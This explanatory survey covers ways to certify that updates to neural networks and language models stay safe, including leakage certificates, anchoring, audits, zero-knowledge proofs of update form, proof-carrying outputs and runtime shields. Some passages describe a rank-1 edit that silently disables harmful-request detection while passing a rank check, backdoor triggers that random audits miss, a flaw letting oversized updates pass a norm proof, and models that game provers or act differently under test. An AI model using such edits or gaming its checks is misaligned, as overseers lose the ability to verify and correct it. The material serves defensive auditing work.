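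For a few properties, the designer can build the network so that every permitted weight is safe from the start. The small network's output, for instance, is a sum of two ReLUs, so it can't be negative whatever the values of the four coefficients. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes a more useful case, a layer built so that its response to certain changes always goes in a known direction. The proof requires only that some of the layer's quantities stay positive and that its functions have a certain form, and the design ensures both for all permitted weights. The guarantee therefore holds at every step of training, with any data and any optimiser, without verification or projection.

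## What can be certified about updates to language models?

Verifiers can't yet handle whole language models, so researchers use weaker certificates for updates to these models. Statistical certificates put an upper bound on how often behaviour changes on a sample of inputs. Cryptographic certificates show that an update has a certain form, such as changing at most 200 weights, without revealing the weights.

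### Declaring a scope before training

Verifiers can't compute bounds over a scope such as "medical questions", but a statistical certificate only requires a way to decide whether each sampled input is in scope. Usama and Qadir decide this for their declared change envelopes with a fixed rule, a score, or a second language model that reads a description of the scope.

The developer publishes a hash of this rule before training starts. Anyone can later check the rule against the hash, so the developer can't expand the scope afterward to include the decisions that changed. The developer also has to report how much of the traffic the scope covers, because a scope that included every input would have zero leakage by definition.

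Let m be the share of inputs in scope, c the share of decisions that changed there, and λ the leakage. The share of all decisions that changed is then

m × c + (1 − m) × λ

One update in the first section taught a model a new filing policy for news articles, and its scope covered 8.9% of inputs. It changed 23.7% of the decisions in scope and 21.8% of those outside. Overall, it changed 0.089 × 23.7% + 0.911 × 21.8%, or about 22%, of decisions, and only about a tenth of these changes were in scope. An auditor can measure λ without knowing the right answers by running the model before and after the update and comparing the decisions.

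### A test that allows constant checking

Suppose an auditor wants 95% confidence that leakage is below 5%. The simplest test is to draw 59 random inputs from outside the scope and accept the update only if the two models agree on all of them. If leakage were 5% or more, the chance of 59 agreements would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

This test is valid only if the auditor fixes the number of inputs beforehand. Otherwise, the auditor can keep adding inputs until the results look good. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an auditor who recalculated a standard bound after every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%.

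Their own test stays valid however often the auditor looks. It keeps a score for every possible leakage rate p, which is the average probability of the results so far over all rates from 0 to 1, divided by their probability if the rate is p. After t inputs with no changed decision, the score is

1 / ((t + 1)(1 − p)ᵗ)

If p is the true rate, the expected score is 1 at every step. A theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can rule out p as soon as it does. For p = 5%, the score first reaches 20 after 158 unchanged decisions.

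The test needs the 99 extra inputs because it lets the auditor stop at any time and choose the leakage limit after seeing the data. If the auditor commits to the 5% limit in advance, another version of the test needs 68 inputs and still allows constant checking. An update that leaks a little takes longer to certify, because each changed decision lowers the score. All these tests assume that the inputs are independent random draws from the traffic and that nobody used them to train or select the update.

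### How far updates leak

Usama and Qadir audited updates to models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Most of the traffic came from a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions in eleven domains. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability.

Some apparent leakage is numerical noise. Servers process inputs in batches, and a different batch can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Re-batching alone changed 0.7% of decisions by an unaltered Qwen model with 7 billion weights and 0.9% by a Llama model with 8 billion. Nearly all the changed decisions were close to ties. No certificate can show leakage below this level unless the developer removes the noise.

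The updates leaked far more than that. Training Qwen on 2,000 medical exam questions changed 22.1% of its decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Most of the decisions that domain and policy updates changed were outside the updates' scope. Ten fine-tuned models published by other people changed 6–14% of all decisions, and one of them, adapted to Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

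The policy update taught models to file science and technology news under business. Its leakage was 21.8% on Qwen and 30.5% on Llama, partly because the models learned to choose option C, which was always business in the training examples. Over 80% of the leaked changes were switches to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9% on Qwen and 11.4% on Llama.

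Declaring a better scope wouldn't have solved the problem. When a language model judged which inputs matched an update's description, its judgements predicted the leaked changes about as well as guessing. A short trial run of the training predicted them much better, but to keep leakage at 5%, the developer would have had to declare a scope covering 19–40% of all traffic.

Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities outside the scope, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The KL divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. An inequality explains part of the connection. If the old model's two most probable answers differ in probability by g, the new model can pick another answer only if the KL divergence on that input is at least g²/2. With probabilities of 0.7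 and 0.2, the divergence must be at least 0.125, but with 0.46 and 0.44, a divergence of 0.0002 may be enough.

### Anchoring the update to the old model

The correlation suggests penalising the divergence directly. In anchoring, the training loss becomes

loss on the new examples + β × average KL divergence from the incumbent on anchor prompts

The anchor prompts are ordinary inputs without correct answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for β = 1. The intended effect is measured in percentage points, as either the gain in accuracy on medical or legal questions or the rise in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

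| Model and update | Leakage, plain | Leakage, anchored | Intended effect, plain | Intended effect, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

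No plain LoRA update could qualify for a 5% certificate. All six anchored updates did with a suitable β, after 200 to 1,750 inputs, and they did so again on held-out questions. On a larger set of medical questions, however, anchoring reduced Qwen's small gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

Other remedies worked less well. Penalising the distance between the old and new weights still left leakage of at least 6.5%, and smaller learning rates never brought leakage from the policy update below 12%. A developer could also keep both models and send the new one only inputs that appear to be in scope. This makes leakage zero by construction, but in the experiments it lost 10–25% of the intended change because the model that sorted the inputs missed many that were in scope.

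Anchoring does not always work. No version of a third model, Mistral, reliably received a 5% certificate, and anchoring failed when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights with a large learning rate. But when they trained the 7- and 8-billion-weight models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, leakage was at most 2% even without anchoring.

The anchor prompts also have to resemble the traffic the developer wants to protect. When the smallest Qwen model learned to solve maths problems, 36% of its short factual answers changed in substance. Multiple-choice anchors reduced this only to 29%, while adding anchors that required written answers reduced it to 12%.

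### Where leakage certificates stop working

The certificates mostly carried over when models wrote out their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Anchored updates changed 1.6–3.4% of these answers, and five of the six updates received a 5% certificate with the main test.

In open-ended chat, by contrast, no update could receive even a 10% certificate, because the old model would have failed the same test against itself. Running the unchanged old model with its inputs batched differently changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by a larger language model. A small rounding difference can change one word early in a response, and the rest then develops differently.

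A low average can also hide a complete change in the model's decisions on one kind of input. One anchored update, meant to alter 400 facts, leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen but changed about 90% of decisions on questions about similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for every group of inputs that matters. Separate certificates still wouldn't protect against the backdoors described earlier, because a random sample will almost never include an input with the attacker's secret trigger.

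### Is the new model worse?

Leakage includes improvements, and it doesn't show whether the changes inside the scope were good. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) instead asks whether an update lowers average accuracy by more than a chosen tolerance. The method, DISCERN, uses the fact that two models can differ in accuracy only where they give different answers. If they disagree on 0.6% of inputs, the new model can be at most 0.6 points less accurate. An auditor with a tolerance of 1 point can then approve the update without knowing any of the correct answers.

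If the models disagree more often, people have to label some of the disagreements. Suppose the models disagree on a share ρ of inputs and the tolerance is ε. The difference between their scores is zero wherever they agree, so its variance is at most ρ, and estimating its average to within ε takes roughly ρ/ε² inputs. Only a share ρ of these inputs need labels, or about ρ²/ε². With ρ = 10% and ε = 1%, this comes to 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, both multiplied by a factor that depends on the required confidence. Balachandran proves that no valid method can do much better.

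The audit remains valid if another model chooses which disagreements to label, even if it chooses badly, as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being chosen. But the choice must not depend on the correct answer. For example, labelling an input because a user complained about the result would bias the estimate.

In tests with a 1-point tolerance, 56% of audits of harmless updates needed no labels. Those where disagreement was too high for the label-free check needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every sampled input. The audits also caught 98.6% of updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points. One such update, which compressed a classifier by halving the rank of its weight matrix, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points, though it might seem as harmless as rounding the weights.

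These figures come mainly from small classifiers trained on fixed features. Harmless updates to those classifiers typically changed at most 0.05% of answers. The updates Usama and Qadir studied usually changed far too many decisions for the label-free check. Balachandran also tested 70 pairs of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but only on classifying news topics and the sentiment of film reviews. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers whose quality another model judges.

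An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse for one language or one group of customers. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, therefore divide the inputs into slices and measure the change in accuracy on each one. The developer subtracts a margin of error from each measured change and keeps the current model if any slice then shows a loss greater than the permitted one.

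A common mistake is to release a model unless a test detects harm. Tests rarely detect harm when there is little data, so the less a developer measures, the more easily a model passes. The proper test instead requires evidence that the loss is within the permitted limit on every slice. In one simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, the new model slightly exceeded the limit on one slice. It passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the proper test in 2.6%. The proper test needs no correction for the number of slices, because a harmful model would have to pass by luck on the slice where it exceeds the limit.

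The method needs a large amount of data. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with one slice per digit, 35–37 images in each slice and a permitted loss of 3 points. It approved no new model in any of five runs, and none in a second experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. With 36 images, the margin of error is √(2 ln 20 / 36) = 0.41, or 41 points. Even if the measured accuracy hadn't changed, the test would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to approve the update. The formula allows for the old and new models disagreeing on every image, so a formula that accounted for how rarely they disagree could need much less data.

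### Rules on changes declared in advance

Regulators already use the idea of declaring a change before making it. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* text makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

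The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", so the exception may not cover a developer who fine-tunes a model by hand and releases a new version. The wording of Article 43 may have changed, because the Commission's online text doesn't yet include the amendments made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

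In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make the planned modifications without a new marketing submission. An earlier version, announced in December 2024 (FDA, 2024), recommended the same three parts.

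Article 43 doesn't specify how a provider should show that a change stayed within its description. Usama and Qadir propose leakage certificates as evidence of this. Each DISCERN audit also produces a record that an outsider can use to recompute the verdict, although Balachandran doesn't claim that such a record satisfies the law.

### Proving the form of an update

A company that fine-tunes a published model may want to keep the new weights secret, even from an auditor. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes how the company could still prove that the update has an agreed form. The publisher of the old model and the company each release a commitment to their weights, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The company then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that a statement about the committed numbers is true, without revealing anything else about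 them.

Shang and colleagues consider three limits on the matrix of weight changes, Δ:

- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is a sum of at most r matrices, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. LoRA updates have this form.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights have changed.

The small network shows how the rank proof works. The coefficients of unit a form the first row of a matrix, and those of unit b form the second. The fine-tuning step adds 0.1 in the top left corner, a change of rank 1. If it had also added 0.1 in the bottom right corner, the rank would have been 2. The protocol turns each matrix into a polynomial by multiplying the entry in row i and column j by Xⁱ⁻¹Yʲ⁻¹ and adding the results, so the rank-2 change becomes 0.1 + 0.1XY.

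A rank-1 change always gives a polynomial of the form f(X)g(Y). To pass off the rank-2 change as rank 1, the company would have to commit to f and g before the auditor picks a random point. Suppose it chooses f(X) = 0.1 + 0.1X and g(Y) = 1. At X = 2 and Y = 3, their product is 0.3, but the true polynomial gives 0.7, so the auditor rejects the proof. No product f(X)g(Y) equals the true polynomial everywhere, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a tiny fraction of points. For matrices up to 4,096 × 4,096 and 256-bit random numbers, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

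The sparsity proof also relies on a random check. The company commits to a list of at most k changes. The auditor then assigns a random number to every weight, and the company proves that the sum of the actual changes, each multiplied by its weight's random number, equals the same sum for the listed changes. If any other weight had changed, the sums would almost certainly differ.

Shang and colleagues tried all three proofs on different parts of GPT-2 after LoRA fine-tuning. Together the proofs took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the weight changes. Creating the proofs took 6.2 minutes, and checking them took 10.5 milliseconds. But the prototype only simulated some of the cryptography, so these times don't show how long a secure version would take.

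They also argue that short proofs are possible only for updates with some such structure. Under their theorem, any proof that at most a certain fraction of n weights changed must have a length proportional to n. The theorem applies only to proofs that nobody could fake, even with unlimited computing power. Ordinary cryptographic proofs can be much shorter. For instance, Shang and colleagues compare their norm proof with a general-purpose one that is only 192 bytes long. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the general-purpose proof would take about 11 hours to create, while theirs takes 19 seconds.

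The argument for the theorem is also incomplete. In it, two people each hold one list of weights, and one of them creates the proof. But by the paper's definition, creating a proof requires both lists.

### A gap in the norm proof

The norm proof has a more serious problem. The auditor draws m random lists of signs, each sign being +1 or −1. For each list, the company multiplies every weight change by its sign, adds up the results and proves that the total lies between −τ and τ, where

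τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

and δ is the permitted chance of error. Shang and colleagues rely on a standard inequality which states that such totals are rarely much larger than the norm of the update. This shows that permitted updates usually pass. To catch a forbidden update, the auditor needs the opposite guarantee, that a large norm often produces a large total. The proof uses the same inequality for this purpose, treating an upper limit on the chance of a large total as if it limited the chance of a small one.

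A simple update contradicts the theorem. With m = 40 and δ = 0.005, the values in the experiments, τ is about 4.4ε. According to the theorem, an update that passes then has a norm of at most 1.35ε, except with a probability of 0.5%. But if the company changes a single weight by 4ε, the norm is four times the limit and every total is either 4ε or −4ε, so the update always passes all 40 checks.

Updates that spread the change over many weights can also pass. If the update's norm is 1.5ε, each total is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5ε. It exceeds τ about 0.34% of the time, so 40 checks should catch only about 13% of such updates. Shang and colleagues report catching 498 out of 500, which doesn't fit the threshold they state.

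Checking the average of the squared totals would probably repair the protocol, because the expected value of that average equals the square of the norm. The repaired version would need its own proof. The rank and sparsity proofs don't depend on the faulty step.

### Small updates with large effects

Proving that an update has a certain form, such as low rank or a small norm, wouldn't show that the model is still safe. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and later layers detect harmful requests by the size of the result along one direction v, a vector of length 1. Replacing W with W − vvᵀW sets that component to zero for every input, so the later layers can no longer detect any harmful request. This change has rank 1. If W has 768 rows and acts about equally strongly in all directions, the Frobenius norm of the change is only 1/√768, or 3.6%, of the norm of W.

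A norm limit implies a limit on how far the outputs can move, as Shang and colleagues note, but the implied limit can be very loose. For single blocks of TinyLlama, Andric calculated upper bounds on magnification of at least 160,000.

An experiment by Usama and Qadir shows how much damage a low-rank update can do. They used LoRA with rank 16 to teach 400 false facts to Qwen. The update changed 98% of decisions outside its scope, and accuracy there fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% that guessing would give. Every training example had rewarded an answer that the incumbent considered false, so the model learned to avoid the incumbent's answers in general. An auditor who checked only that the rank was at most 16 would have approved this update.

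That experiment didn't measure safety behaviour, but Usama and Qadir cite two studies that did. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that narrow fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and Betley and colleagues (2025) found that it can cause misbehaviour well beyond the subject of the training examples. This doesn't happen with every update. Usama and Qadir found that only 1.4–2.1% of responses to 720 unsafe prompts switched between refusing and complying after the medical update, compared with 0.3–1.0% from re-batching alone. The medical and fact-editing updates both used rank 16, so the rank couldn't have been used to predict which one would be destructive.

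A proof of form is more useful when combined with a safe weight region, because it could then show that a company's secret weights lie inside that region.

### Proofs of correct training

A company can also prove how it produced the new weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system that creates zero-knowledge proofs of an entire LoRA fine-tuning run. The proof covers the calculation of the model's outputs, the gradients and every weight update, without revealing the weights or training data. The system works on models with billions of weights, though its developers still want to reduce the hardware and time each proof takes.

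Such a proof rules out some forms of cheating that a rank limit allows. The matrix W − vvᵀW from the example above passes a rank check, but a company that inserted it by hand couldn't prove it came from the declared training procedure. If the company had also committed to its training data beforehand, it couldn't secretly add harmful examples later. But correctly executed training doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The update that taught Qwen 400 false facts came from an ordinary training run, and a proof of training would have shown only that every step was carried out correctly.

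## Can single outputs be certified instead of weights?

A developer can also check each output instead of the weights, accepting an output only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification S. If the proof checker is sound, every accepted output meets S, whatever the weights are.

An update can still change how often the model succeeds. If a bad round of fine-tuning cuts the share of accepted outputs from 90% to 40%, users wait longer or more often get nothing, but every output they receive still meets S. This works like proof-carrying code, with a neural network producing the outputs.

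### Code that comes with a proof

Suppose a user wants a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers a and b, neither of them negative. The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone writes the specification: for all a and b, the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.
2. The model writes a program: if a ≥ b, return a, otherwise return b.
3. The model writes a proof. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least b by assumption. If a < b, the result is b, which is larger than a. In both cases the result is one of the two numbers.
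4. The checker confirms each step, and confirms that the proof ends in exactly the specification from step 1.
5. If the checker accepts, the developer releases the program. If not, the model tries again or the developer keeps the old program.

If the model swapped the two cases and returned the smaller number, it could not prove the result correct, because 3 is not at least 5. After an update, the model might output a different program, such as (a + b + |a − b|)/2. That program needs its own proof, but the specification and the checker stay the same.

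In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. But a model under pressure to pass might also take a shortcut, such as proving an easier theorem than the one it was given. The company Axiom guards against this with a second program, a comparator, that checks the theorem itself. People at Axiom also review the specification and the version of the code that the proof is about, since no checker can verify that these match what the user wanted.

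### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a joint project with the company Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

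*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Claude's proofs about 239 test programs. Each proof shows that a program ends normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Fuzz testing can only show that a program hasn't crashed so far, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits and a test can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof-checking language like Lean, and Rocq's small kernel checked them.

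Nobody could read these proofs in full. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and the whole project needed about 180 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion. The length doesn't matter for trust, because an outsider only has to trust the kernel, the formal description of the computer, and the theorem's statement.

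Some of the libraries had bugs that made the theorem false until Claude patched them. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem covers only the patched version. Claude also failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

Such proofs used to take years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. Its proof took 20 person-years and needed 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's project took a few weeks. The two are not fully comparable, because seL4's developers proved that the kernel meets a detailed specification, while most of Claude's theorems only rule out crashes and similar failures. Claude did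 prove one result of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

The theorems also assume a simplified computer. Each program runs in a single thread on a modelled RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while it runs. Most servers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete run of one Linux program on an x86 chip.

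Both projects prove theorems about machine instructions rather than source code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine the result. Trying to prove the specification for the actual instructions would also expose the overflow error in (a + b + |a − b|)/2. This formula is correct for whole numbers of any size, but unsigned 8-bit numbers stop at 255. For a = 200 and b = 100, the sum 300 wraps around to 44, and the program returns (44 + 100)/2 = 72 instead of 200.

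### Theorems

In mathematics, specifying what to prove is often easier than proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it. In 2024, a community project led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began translating the proof into Lean, a task expected to take several years.

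Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions that Lean reports. A useless or oddly phrased intermediate theorem couldn't make the final one false. Retraining Claude wouldn't change how certain the theorem is.

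### Predictions with a floor

Most networks produce outputs that nobody can prove right or wrong when the network is used. A checker can still limit how far each new prediction differs from the old network's. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which process items connected by links. Its main test uses a model that predicts the subjects of research papers from a citation network.

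The incumbent's weights stay frozen. An update proposes changes to the values inside the network while it runs, and the method admits only as much of each change as it can certify. It guarantees a floor for the probability of every class:

p_served ≥ e^(−H) × p_incumbent

With H = 0.1, the factor e^(−H) is about 0.905. If the incumbent gives a class a probability of 0.90, the served prediction must therefore give it at least 0.81.

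A floor on each class's probability limits how much the loss can rise, even when the correct class is unknown. A classifier's usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct class. If every class keeps at least e^(−H) times its original probability, the loss can rise by at most H, whichever class is correct.

To establish the floor, the method bounds how much the incumbent's remaining layers, the "reference tail", could magnify each admitted change. This gives a limit r on the distance between the adapted and original values just before the last layer. The last layer turns these values into class scores, and the gap between any two scores can change by at most Γr, where Γ is the largest distance between the weight lists of any two classes. Each probability therefore stays at least e^(−Γr) times its original value, so the floor holds if Γr is at most H. If Γ is 2 and H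 is 0.1, the floor holds for r up to 0.05.

A separate checker recomputes these bounds after the run, with an allowance for rounding errors. If the bounds fail this check, the method tries a tighter calculation. If that also fails, it falls back to the incumbent's predictions for the whole call (one request, which covered 4,096 papers in the main test). A poor update can therefore cause more fallbacks, but it can't push the output below the floor.

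The main test used H = 1, a much looser setting under which a probability of 0.90 may fall to 0.33. A second limit held the average worst-case rise in loss for each call to 0.05, so if all papers count equally, at most 5% of them could use their full allowance. The table compares results over 2,048 calls. Gain is the average reduction in loss, in thousandths. A call counts as worse if its loss rose by more than 0.002, and the figures in that column are upper bounds with 95% confidence.

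| Method | Gain | Calls made worse | Time relative to incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update without protection | 3.9 | 8.81% | 2.18 |
| Reference-Tail Trust | 6.5 | 0.95% | 1.42 |
| Same, with the average limit at 0.002 | 2.0 | none, by proof | 1.42 |
| Correcting the incumbent's final output | 5.6 | 1.07% | 1.25 |
| Mixing old and new outputs | 5.1 | 1.13% | 2.18 |

The method fell back on the incumbent in only 7 calls. With 95% confidence, at most 0.51% of individual predictions changed from right to wrong. Restricting the update increased the gain, because the unrestricted version did more harm on some papers. But the gain is small, since a reduction of 0.0065 corresponds to raising the probability of the correct class from 0.800 to about 0.805.

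Much simpler rules can guarantee the same floor. If a developer runs both networks and serves 90.5% of the old probability plus 9.5% of the new one, no class can fall below 90.5% of its old value. The output corrector in the table also meets the floor and is faster. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez found that their method's advantage came mainly from papers where the useful evidence was more than two links away, or where the update's internal effects almost cancelled out. The corrector did better on the remaining papers.

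The method also loses its speed advantage on ordinary weight updates. When the proposal came from a retrained network, the method took 2.24 times as long as the incumbent, while running the two networks one after the other took 2.00 times as long. For a LoRA update, the figures were 2.27 and 2.03.

The floor covers every prediction, whereas the statistical certificates cover an update as a whole. It also protects the existing model's mistakes, as an equivalence proof does.

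### Shields for controllers

A car's controller can't withhold its output and try again later, because the car keeps moving, so it needs a safe action to fall back on. A runtime shield is a small program that checks each command before it takes effect and substitutes the safe action if the command fails the check.

In Komendantskaya's example of one car following another, the proof required the network itself to brake hard enough. If the car in front keeps a constant speed, a shield could instead allow any output from the network that leaves the gap longer than the stopping distance, v²/2B, a moment later. Otherwise, the shield would brake at rate B.

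Suppose B is 5 metres per second squared, the cars approach each other at v = 10 metres per second, and the gap is 12 metres. The network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, v would be 10.2, the gap 10.99 metres and the braking distance 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres, so the shield allows it. If the network then outputs the same acceleration again, the gap would shrink to 9.96 metres while the braking distance grew to 10.82. The shield brakes instead, and the gap stops closing at 0.59 metres.

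This argument works for every possible network, so fine-tuning can't invalidate it. A network that constantly triggers the shield would make the ride unpleasant but wouldn't cause a collision. But the proof depends on correct assumptions about the physics. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the braking distance from 10.2 metres per second is 13 metres, and the cars collide even though the shield worked as designed.

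### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for building AI systems whose safety people can prove. Both then joined 15 others for a broader position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that a safe system should have three parts:

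- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

In the car example, the equations of motion are the world model, "the gap never reaches zero" is the specification, and the induction over time steps is the certificate. The guarantee may be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

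Their main argument is that tests can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

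Critics doubt that the first two parts can exist for the harms that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts the comparison with structural engineering but thinks it counts against the proposal. Engineers use models of physical forces to estimate what a bridge will tolerate. Guaranteed safe AI would go far beyond that, because it would add a formal definition of safety and derive strong proofs from it. Dickson argues that researchers lack both adequate specifications and adequate models for physical and social harms. For example, to prove that a chatbot's advice won't hurt anyone, researchers would need equations for how people respond to advice.

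Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that neither "harm" nor "causation" is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions that fit one particular context. They also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and to err on the side of caution where possible. One of their own examples suggests that this is hard. A self-driving car might pass a million miles of tests and then become less safe because human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They use the example to show the weakness of testing, but a world model would have to predict the same change.

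In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that AI would soon transform the field. He cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which he believed would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The first prediction has come true, as the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the 239 test programs show, and software applications have followed. But faster proving doesn't answer Dickson's objection that the specifications and models are missing, because someone still has to state the theorem to be proved.

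Funding has since gone towards areas where people can state it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the position paper appeared, runs a programme on mathematically guaranteed AI. In the second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, one branch develops the foundations of AI-assisted formal methods, and the other applies existing methods that work to important practical problems. The thesis includes control systems for physical machinery among those that should have such guarantees. These systems are closer to the following car than to a chatbot, and success with them would not address Dickson's point about social harms.

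### Wrong specifications

Even for code, a proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the specification for the larger of two numbers had left out "equal to one of them", the program could return a + b. For 3 and 5 it would return 8, which is at least 3 and at least 5, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

Ruling out crashes still leaves many such errors, such as a program paying the same invoice twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies these bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic compared four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best, but searching for bugs doesn't guarantee that none remain.

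*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an engineering lead at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software package. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but don't think it settles whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system.

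Letting the model write the specification also makes the guarantee depend on the model's weights again. An update could then change the specification, and the checker could not detect the change. The developer can avoid this by fixing the specification beforehand or having people review it, as Axiom does.

Another option is to test the specification. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. Nobody can prove that this description matches the standard interpreter, CPython, so the researchers ran over 1.7 million random programs on both. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and that the other 850 or so were known special cases. This is good evidence about the description, but it covers only the programs that were run.

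A proof can also miss errors in the parts of a system it assumes are correct. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the quality of formal verification depends both on sound proofs and on how well the verified model matches the real system. For example, *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Fuzzing it revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on but the proof didn't cover. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system that produces cryptographic proofs of correct computation. The system's developers had announced a formal verification effort in 2025, but the theorems covered only certain parts of the system.

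### Outputs with no formal meaning

Nobody can write a specification for most of what people ask of a chatbot. A checker can confirm that a letter has fewer than 300 words or that the sums in a business plan add up, but not that the letter is tactful or the plan sensible. If a checker can prove two of an answer's ten claims, the certificate covers only those two, but a reader who sees the word "verified" may well trust the other eight.

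A developer could use a second language model to judge outputs that a fixed program can't check. This may work well in practice, but the second model can be wrong, and updating its weights can change its verdicts. A guarantee holds through every update only if the checker is a fixed program and its rule captures what people care about.

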